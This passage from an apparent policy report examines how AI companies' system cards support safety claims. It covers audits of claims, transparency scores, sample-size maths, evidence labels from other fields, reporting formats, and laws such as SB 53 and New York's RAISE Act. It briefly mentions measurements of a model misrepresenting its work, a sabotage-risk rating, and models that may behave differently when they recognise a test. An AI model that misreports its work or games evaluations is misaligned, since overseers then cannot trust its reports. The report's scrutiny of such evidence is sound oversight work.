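The low score for developers is still worth taking seriously. Reports published at release by companies averaged 0.56, against 0.77 for academic developers. (The overall 0.77 for developers may therefore include reports published after release, since no type of developer averaged more than that at release.) These averages also don't show how often claims lack support. A score of 1.0 could mean that every report mentioned the topic vaguely, or that a third of them gave full details and the rest gave nothing. This report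 usually counts a vague mention as an unsupported claim, but an omission as no claim at all.

Developers sometimes prefer to leave a subject out. In interviews for the study, one said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A count of unsupported claims would not include these omissions, so a company could improve its rate by dropping a difficult subject. The study doesn't cover biosecurity and similar dangers, so it provides little evidence about the claims that safety frameworks depend on.

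### The Transparency Index

The Index measures omissions directly. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

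Most of the 100 indicators cover subjects unrelated to safety claims, such as water use, copyright licenses and the five largest government contracts. A few are directly relevant, including whether outsiders could reproduce a company's evaluations of risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose that they ran evaluations but often give too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

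The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. Some of the decline must come from changes to the Index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, says that this was the first edition to change the indicators and that the team made several of them harder to meet. The set of companies also changed, and the four newly scored ones included both companies that scored 14.

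Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to report on their own practices, but in 2025 only 30% did. The team gathered the information itself for the other companies it scored, including Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. A few drops in disclosure are clearly real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The 17-point fall also reflects a harder test and less help from companies, though, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

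### Why the percentages don't combine

Combining the two audits of claims into a single figure would mean very little. About 157 of Mahule's 412 claims were well supported and 13 of Chaudhury's 61 were directly verifiable, which together makes about 170 of 473, or 36%. That figure mostly reflects Mahule's audit, which had nearly seven times as many claims. It also treats "well supported" and "directly verifiable" as the same thing, though a claim can have good evidence behind it that readers are unable to check.

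The other results can't be added to the sum either, because none of them measures the share of claims that have support. A company's score of 40 on the Index doesn't mean that 40% of its claims have support, and an average of 0.86 out of 2 can't be converted into such a percentage. Zhu's rates of silent revision describe changes to promises.

Whether readers can verify a claim is also separate from the kind of support it has. OpenAI measured how often gpt-5-thinking misrepresented its work, but that measurement might well fail Chaudhury's test because readers don't have the tasks. A company may state without support that its web crawler obeys website operators' instructions, yet any operator can check this.

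The audits support the view that readers often can't check what companies publish. But none of these results takes the wording of claims into account, so they can't show how often companies overstate the support for their claims.

### Looking for a direct count

A search found no study that counts how many declarations companies present as measurements, though the search wasn't exhaustive and one may exist. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) is the closest in subject. It compares system cards and the language they use about safety and safeguards.

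*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) is closer in method. It audits 17 claims that a model performs as well after compression, which shrinks it so that it costs less to run. Two models can have the same average score and still get different questions right, so checking such a claim properly requires their answers to the individual questions. None of the 16 eligible sources had released matching answers for the two models. The audit concerns a narrow technical claim rather than safety, but it shows how to compare a specific kind of claim with the evidence it needs.

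Its record-keeping would also suit an audit of system cards. The published files include a table of all 17 claims and the verdict on each. When the verdicts changed in a later revision, the old version stayed online so that readers could see the correction. The release omits the sources' full text for copyright reasons, but it includes links, version numbers and a digital fingerprint of each captured file. An audit of system cards would need those fingerprints even more, because companies edit the cards after publication, and a claim that looks overstated on the first day might not a week later.

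A direct count would start from a complete list of cards published in a set period and pick passages from them at random. Choosing the most striking passages, as Stein-Perlman did, is a good way to find problems but can't give a rate. One pair of readers would label the support for each claim, and a second pair, working separately, would label how much support the wording suggests. Comparing the two sets of labels would give the overstatement rate.

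### How many claims it would take

The number of declarations needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

If the true rate is about 20% and the margin is five percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or 246 declarations. A rate near 50% requires the largest sample, 385 declarations. If half the claims in the cards are declarations, the readers would have to label about 492 claims to find 246 declarations.

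The formula also assumes that the declarations are independent, and declarations from the same card aren't. The same people wrote them under the same policy on what to disclose. If a company decides not to publish its thresholds, for example, every claim in the card that a score fell below a threshold will have the same weakness. A second such claim from that card tells an auditor less about companies in general than a claim from a different card would. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

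effective number = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the average number of claims per card, and *r* measures how alike claims from the same card are. The value of *r* is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different cards, and 1 if they all get the same verdict.

Chaudhury's 61 claims came from 16 documents, or about 3.8 per document. If the correlation between claims in the same document (*r*) were 0.2, which is only a guess, the 61 claims would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 13–33% to about 11–36%. Mahule reports an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. A simple formula for 412 independent claims gives almost exactly the same interval, so the calculation probably ignored the grouping of claims within documents. With the same guess for *r*, the interval would be about 32% to 44%.

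For a new count, the correction favors taking a few declarations from each of many cards. This table shows what it would take to match 246 independent declarations if *r* were 0.1:

| Declarations per card | Declarations needed | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 345 | 69 |
| 20 | 714 | 36 |

Finding enough cards may be harder than reading them. Only a dozen or so companies publish them, and cards from one company resemble each other for the same reasons that claims within a card do. Auditors could avoid this problem by labeling every declaration in every card that, say, five companies published in 2026. The result would have no sampling error, but it would apply only to those companies in that year.

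The readers' mistakes would still distort the rate, just as a judge's errors distort a measured rate of successful attacks. If companies overstated 10% of their declarations, readers who caught 80% of the overstatements but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would report a rate of about 17%, however many declarations they labeled.

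## How other fields mark unverified claims, and whether readers notice

Labels showing what a claim rests on are useful only if readers notice and understand them. Several older fields attach such labels, or have rules that tie a claim's wording to the evidence for it. Researchers have tested how people read some of these labels and wordings.

### Products, accounts and advertisements

In manufacturing, the main question is who vouches for the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, distinguishes three parties. The first party provides the product. The second is a buyer or someone else with a user's interest in it. The third is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A statement that the product meets a set of requirements is called a declaration if it comes from the first party and a certification if it comes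 from a third party.

ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for both a company's own declaration and an outside body's statement, while this report uses it only for the second. Someone who finds the word in a technical document therefore can't assume that an outsider was involved. ISO/IEC is stricter than this report about declarations, which must follow from a review of evidence against stated requirements. OpenAI's finding that some of GPT-5's outputs were low in severity wouldn't count as a declaration under ISO/IEC's definition, because OpenAI gave no requirement for the outputs to meet.

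The vocabulary also separates verification, which confirms a claim about something that has already happened, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. An outsider could verify a test score, but could only validate a company's expectation that its safeguards will hold after release. If a company controls an outside consultant, the consultant's work counts as the company's own. By that criterion, Anthropic's veto over METR's October review is a reason to be somewhat cautious about calling the review third-party work.

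Accountants tell readers how much checking took place. Companies listed in the United States mark their quarterly accounts "unaudited", although an outside accountant has normally reviewed them. In a review, the accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line. This gives limited assurance, and under international standards the accountant concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. In an audit, the accountant also tests the records behind the figures. This gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are fair.

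A reader who knows the convention can therefore tell from the wording how deep the check was. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for audits of AI companies have a similar purpose, but AI evaluators have no agreed wording for them. Under the accountants' convention, a check as light as METR's October review would have supported only a negative conclusion, not an endorsement of Anthropic's rating.

US advertising law comes close to banning companies from overstating the basis of a claim. The FTC (1984), the main US consumer-protection agency, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement uses the words "tests prove", the company must have at least the level of support it advertised. The same applies to support that the advertisement implies, provided the interpretation is reasonable. If a system card counted as advertising, an unsupported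 assurance placed among test scores could break the rule.

When an advertisement neither states nor implies how much evidence supports its claim, the amount required depends partly on the harm that could result if the claim is false. Greater potential harm requires more evidence, which is the reverse of the pattern that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe in AI research. A company that tests a claim only after making it still breaks the rule, though the agency might decide not to prosecute if the test supports the claim.

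Readers don't see the company's evidence, which the company keeps and the agency requests privately, so they depend on the threat of enforcement. That threat is real in health advertising, where the FTC has settled or adjudicated more than 200 cases about health-related products since 1998. Regulators have also begun to bring consumer-protection cases against AI companies.

### Standard terms for expert judgment

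Forecasts about the climate or a foreign government depend heavily on judgment, as AI risk ratings do. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, uses two scales. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Its likelihood scale gives a probability. US intelligence agencies have a similar likelihood scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis.

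| Climate panel | Probability | US intelligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

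An 85% probability is "likely" in a climate report and "very likely" in an intelligence report, so a reader who doesn't know which scale applies can easily misjudge the odds.

The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their own assumptions and judgments, as Anthropic mostly did with its staff survey for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible" would meet the requirements of either system less well, because it gives no range of probabilities and doesn't separate how likely the harm is from how sure Anthropic is.

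Attaching numbers to words like "likely" doesn't remove every ambiguity. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the climate panel calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics, which define probability differently. Dethier reads "likely" as meaning only that the evidence fits a hypothesis fairly well under whichever method the scientists used.

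### How people read "very unlikely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the climate panel's probability terms as intended. They recruited 223 people around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and had each read 13 sentences taken or adapted from a climate report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the writers meant, and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant. One group had no guidance, a second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each term.

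The table helped only a little. With it, 13.5% of the ranges people gave for the four main terms fell entirely inside the official ones, compared with 6.1% without it. The panel defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but about half the people in each group gave ranges entirely above that. Readers tended to interpret every term as closer to the middle of the scale than it was meant to be. When a company calls a risk very unlikely, this tendency leads readers to overestimate the risk, which is the more cautious error. Readers also differed widely from one another, which is a larger problem.

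*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, collected almost 11,000 responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. One group had the table of definitions, and the other always saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Both groups had the same information, and only its location differed. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, told the panel that people who saw the range in the sentence came significantly closer to the official meanings and distinguished the terms better, a pattern that was stable across samples. Some of this may only show that people can repeat a number they have just read, although the people with the table could have done the same and mostly didn't.

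Definitions closer to ordinary usage also seem to help. In a reanalysis that Budescu describes, researchers derived new ranges from what American participants said probability terms meant in daily life. Australian and British participants' answers matched the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Part of the gain came from the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which were wider and so included more answers.

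### The dietary-supplement disclaimer

The closest parallel to marking a claim as the company's own word is a notice on American dietary supplements. Under a 1994 law, makers can claim without approval that a product supports heart health, for example, but they must print on the label, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." They must also state that the product isn't meant to treat or prevent any disease.

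*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes two experiments by other researchers on supplements, one with 78 supplement users and one with 199 people. The disclaimer didn't change people's opinion of the product in the intended direction in either experiment, and in the second it improved supplement users' opinion. A warning that too large a dose could cause high blood pressure, a heart attack or a stroke did make people think the product was less safe.

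Other studies found much the same. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarizes a review of 11 of them, in which people mostly missed the disclaimer or said it hadn't affected their view. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly believed that a government agency must approve supplements as effective before they can be sold. According to the trade magazine MM&M, many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as legal protection for the maker.

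Green and Armstrong oppose mandatory disclaimers on principle, and their experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest. They ran it for a court case in Florida, where dentists who advertised a credential in implant dentistry had to add that state and national dental bodies didn't recognize it. Among people who saw the disclaimer, 21% recommended a dentist without the credential, compared with 13% of those who didn't see it. But each group had only about 100 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point difference runs from roughly −2 to 18 points, and the disclaimer may have had no effect.

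Moving a qualification away from the claim is risky too. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed each of 2,239 American adults one of four fish oil labels, chosen at random. One had "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and, in smaller type on the back, a statement that the research wasn't conclusive. Of the people who saw this label, 60.3% thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9% of those whose label had no health claim. The small print clearly didn't remove the claim's effect. It may have reduced it, but no group saw the front claim without the small print for comparison.

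### Grades for evidence

The FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* compared written qualifications with letter grades for the strength of the evidence. For a supplement, people who saw grades from A to D distinguished all four levels, while people who saw the written versions mostly distinguished only the weakest level from the rest. In an FTC study of advertisements, careful wording could affect how certain people thought the science was, but none of the disclaimers tested conveyed that the evidence had serious limits.

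Grades did not reliably lower the benefit people expected, though. When a claim about a food carried a B grade, people rated the food 0.92 points more likely to reduce disease than when the same claim had no qualification. A D grade on a supplement lowered ratings of the evidence by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on the benefit people expected. The written qualifications for the same weak claims lowered the expected benefit by about 1.2 points.

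People may have read the grade as a verdict on the product. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* reports that most American consumers misread qualified health claims this way, taking them as a sign of quality instead of a description of the evidence.

### Public-sector buyers of AI

Governments that buy AI systems employ people to examine them, whereas shoppers may only glance at a supplement label. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks AI vendors to complete. The form draws partly on a factsheet that IBM researchers proposed and described as a supplier's declaration of conformity, a term from product standards. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed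 forms.

Vendors generally explained the purpose of their products well. But 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 referred to some measure of performance without giving a number. Vendors who did give a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", typically described the test data only as internal or proprietary. None had used a public dataset. Because the coalition publishes completed forms, many vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise and worried that competitors would read anything more detailed.

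Buyers wanted evidence that a system was good enough for their purposes, and the forms rarely supplied it. Many agencies also lacked the expertise to judge a technical answer. One finance specialist didn't want technical detail, only an account of how the product solved the problem. In place of measurements of the AI's accuracy or bias, buyers often relied on outside certificates for security or management practices. These certificates are real attestations, but they don't cover accuracy or bias.

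Vague answers can still be useful to a buyer who follows them up. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency can ask what the reviewers do. Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works best as the start of a conversation like this. That advice is sound for procurement, where the vendor has a reason to answer because it wants the sale, but most readers of a system card have no such influence over the company.

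The study is limited evidence about readers. It recruited participants through the coalition and from agencies already evaluating AI, who probably take documentation more seriously than most people. It also didn't test what anyone understood from a particular form.

### Labels for system cards

A label on an AI company's claim should probably be specific and appear in the same sentence as the claim. Readers made better use of numbers in the sentence than of numbers in a separate table, and a warning about particular harms changed opinions, while a general notice about evaluation did not. A footnote with the word "declaration", defined in a glossary, would therefore probably achieve little. A plain phrase beside the claim, such as "our staff's judgment; no test result", is more likely to work.

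The FDA's experiment suggests that people who see "measurement" next to a claim may mistake it for a mark of approval. A short description such as "369 attempts, tested by the company" looks less like a grade and gives more information.

Some of the discouraging results may not apply to specialists reading technical documents. Most supplements carry the same notice, so it can't help anyone choose between them, whereas labels in a system card would vary from claim to claim. Specialists also read more slowly and know more about what a test can show. But time and expertise don't guarantee understanding. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment in which 600 physicians and pharmacists could study an advertisement for as long as they liked. A disclaimer stating that two drug companies with similar names were unconnected only reduced wrong answers from 58% to 46%.

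Labels may also have less effect on readers who already hold an opinion. In the fish oil study, people who already took fish oil gave similar answers whichever label they saw. AI specialists may have equally firm views about particular companies. Journalists and customers who read only the summary of a card are probably more like the participants in the consumer experiments.

None of these experiments tested labels that show what kind of support each claim in a technical document has, so the effect of such labels on specialists is unknown. A fairly inexpensive study could measure it by giving some readers a labeled passage from a system card and others the same passage without labels, then asking what evidence the company had for each claim. If labels raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 55%, a study with about 170 readers in each group would detect the difference four times out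 of five. The researchers should also ask how safe readers think the model is, because labels could help them understand the evidence and still, like the letter grades, give them too much confidence in the product.

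## Reporting standards and laws that would separate the kinds of support

A company's claim that "the model does not cross the biological threshold" is usually a declaration, because it depends on someone's judgment of the test results. Researchers have proposed reporting formats that would show readers more of the basis for such claims, and lawmakers have placed duties on the companies that publish them. None of these formats or laws sorts claims into the four kinds of support, but some would make doing so much easier.

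### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed format, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with people or other models, and the company's interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Only information in the report counts, so a company gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

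For a claim about a threshold, the most useful criterion is whether the company describes what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Doing so earns half credit. For full credit, the company must also say whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider.

A related criterion is that companies report which scores on each test would rule a dangerous ability in or out. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, since a multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. Companies must also report how long their staff had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreements about what the results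 meant.

A company that followed these rules might replace the sample claim with something like this (the details are invented): "Before testing, we agreed with an outside institute that scores of 60% or more on two of our three tests would count as crossing the threshold. The model scored 48%, 52% and 66%. Our seven reviewers had nine days, and two of them thought the third result was enough to cross the threshold." The scores are measurements, and anyone can check them against the rule. The conclusion that the model lacks the dangerous ability is still a declaration, because it depends on the company's judgment that the rule is a good one, but readers can now see that judgment and argue with it.

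McCaslin and colleagues don't penalize a company for omitting hazardous details if it confirms that it gave them to an independent body and that body vouches for them. This gives companies a reason to seek attestation for what readers can't see. But a statement printed in the company's own report is weaker than one the outside body publishes itself, unless readers can find out who controlled the wording.

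*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores before finalizing them.

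Of the 23 criteria Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. One of the seven covered what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published cut-offs for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the results would combine to indicate a higher or lower risk.

Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test VCT, which suggested no progress. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini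 beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

The list of missing items is more useful than the score. All the criteria count equally, so a company that explained everything except what would have changed its conclusion would lose only one point. McCaslin and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a report that falls short on any criterion as insufficient for independent scrutiny.

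### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM has little on who chose and paid the testers. Audit Cards, the format Staufer and colleagues proposed, cover this along with the testers' expertise, their access to the model, the time and computing power they had, and any review of their work. The testers should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. All this can go in a section of a system card instead of a separate document.

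If the company supported the sample claim with outside testing, an Audit Card would show whether the outside testers used a version without safeguards, how long they had it and who paid them. It should also state when the finding no longer holds, for example after substantial further training. Any claim that a model is below a threshold needs such conditions, but none of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined gave them. The format covers the evaluation itself, so a company could provide a complete Audit Card without explaining how it reached its own verdict from the testers' results.

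For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues built software that collects published scores and adds four signals to them. The signals show whether the settings needed to rerun a test are available, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The signal for who reported the score comes closest to separating a company's own measurement from an outsider's, but it relies on the reporting party's description of its relationship to the developer.

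The default view shows these signals in plain language. If the prompt settings are missing, for example, readers see "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Experiments in other fields suggest that people are most likely to use this kind of label, a specific phrase next to the score.

The sample claim wouldn't get an Evaluation Card, because the format applies to scores and the claim is a verdict about a threshold. The cards could help a reader check a public benchmark that the company cited as evidence, but the median benchmark in the collection had only 10.7% of its documentation filled in.

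### The claim inventory and its three tiers

The proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues starts from the claim itself. Researchers submitting a paper to NeurIPS would list each safety claim in it, along with the system they tested, the testing conditions, the uncertainties and the materials a reviewer would need. They would also assign each claim to one of three tiers, depending on who could see the evidence. The rules are for scientific papers, but a company could adopt them for a system card. Applied to the sample claim, they would work roughly like this:

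| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the company could write |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | "The model does not cross the biological threshold", if the published tests support it |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | The same claim, with the reviewers' caveats beside it |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | "Internal tests that we can't share gave us no cause for concern. We don't offer them as evidence that the model is below the threshold." |

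The wording in the last row follows from a rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues call right-scaling. If no outsider may see the evidence for a claim, even in confidence, whoever makes the claim must weaken it accordingly. They can still mention the unseen evidence as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that it is ready for release.

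They illustrate the system with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's main claim is that the model stays below a threshold for help with weapons, based on 2,400 prompts too dangerous to publish. A panel examines the prompts in confidence and finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample. The testers didn't give the model the software it would need to act as an agent. Nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognized the test. A reader would learn from the second caveat that the claim doesn't cover the model as an agent, which is how many customers might use it.

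The tiers don't correspond exactly to kinds of support. A company could publish every test it ran and still reach the verdict by its own judgment, so a claim in the public tier can be a declaration. The controlled tier is closest to attestation, because the panel publishes a 200- to 500-word statement on whether the evidence is adequate.

Right-scaling is a good rule for claims about a model, but a company also has to make decisions, sometimes on evidence it can't share. It should be able to say that it decided to release a model partly because of secret tests, since its own word is enough to establish what it decided. Companies should rarely use the restricted tier. Reed and colleagues note that several companies already share many details of their evaluations with outside organizations such as national AI safety institutes, so a company that puts its biological tests in the restricted tier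 should have to explain why no such institute could see them.

### A duty to list every change

The sample claim also depends on how the company worded the threshold at the time, since a model can be below this year's threshold but above last year's. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions leave out many changes, and proposes requiring each company to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthened or weakened it.

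A redline, the marked-up copy that Anthropic publishes for some revisions, would meet most of this duty automatically, but marked edits don't always make the direction of a change clear. In the redline that Zhu traced in full, the direction was missing for two of the five material changes.

The duty would also have to cover files that companies replace without a new version number. Zhu found nine cases of a company changing the text under the same label or at the same web address, two of them material. Companies should keep the old versions available as well. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

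A list of changes would show whether the company had moved the threshold since it tested its previous model, but not what kind of support the sample claim has.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

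California's frontier model law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports must include the assessment results, the involvement of outside evaluators "if any", and the steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card with this information meets the reporting requirement.

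A company making the sample claim would therefore have to disclose the result of its biological assessment and whether outsiders took part, which helps readers begin to separate the company's word from an outsider's. But the law doesn't require the company to use outside evaluators or to distinguish a test score from the judgment it based on the score. The company could give its verdict as the result and say that no outsiders took part, leaving readers with only a declaration.

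The redaction rules better separate secret evidence from missing evidence. Companies can remove material from public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), they must describe the kind of material they removed, justify removing it, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then tell that evidence exists, although they still can't judge how good it is.

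SB 53 also bans two kinds of false or misleading statement, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was made honestly and was "reasonable under the circumstances".

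The exception protects a company that honestly and reasonably judged its model to be below the threshold, even if it was wrong. A company that made the same claim with no evidence would presumably find it harder to show that the claim was reasonable. Overstating the evidence might count as misleading even if the model was below the threshold, for example if the company implied that it had run tests when it had only consulted its staff. How far the ban reaches will depend on how courts interpret "misleading" and "reasonable".

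Vague frameworks make the exception more useful to companies. A company accused of breaking an ambiguous promise, as OpenAI was over GPT-5.3-Codex, could argue that its reading was reasonable, even if a court would have read the promise differently.

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, penalties apply to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes the promises in a framework enforceable, which is an advance on voluntary commitments but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

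Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading developers earn far more than $500 million.

Another amendment exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public disclosure. Large developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. If a company made the sample claim about a model it hadn't released, state officials might see the support for it, but the public would have no right to see it.

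*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The first part of this approach is already in place. *Trust but Verify* says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and until it does, much of what companies disclose will rest on their own word.

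Companies that change their frameworks must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed and can leave out most of what changed. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it made companies' accounts of their changes more complete.

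### The EU Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a model report before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks. In the report, they must justify their decision to release the model and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. STREAM has a similar criterion, that a report should state what would have changed its conclusion, and none of the three companies met it in spring 2025.

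The Code also goes further than California on outside evaluation. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, and found only two that required or recommended reporting what access and resources evaluators had. One of the two was the EU's rules, including an earlier draft of the Code, the third.

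The main drawback for the public is that regulators may be able to tell what kind of support the sample claim has while ordinary readers can't. The full model report goes to the AI Office, and companies publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, include a changelog explaining how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. According to Zhu, a changelog could meet this requirement by describing the changes only in general terms, without listing each one. Zhu adds that the AI Office already receives everything it would need to check each company's changelog against the framework's text.

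New York's governor signed the state's equivalent, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and the law will take effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

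The amendments brought the law closer to California's. They adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. The department might be able to use this authority to specify how companies present their evidence. A short rule could require every claim about a threshold to include the test results, the person or body that made the judgment, and the name of any outside reviewer.

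For the sample claim, the three regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Must the company say what kind of support the claim has? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Partly: it must disclose the assessment's result and any outside involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in effect for companies that signed | Largely, but to the AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
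| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Unclear until the department makes its rules |

### The White House accord and California's lawsuit

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check those controls.

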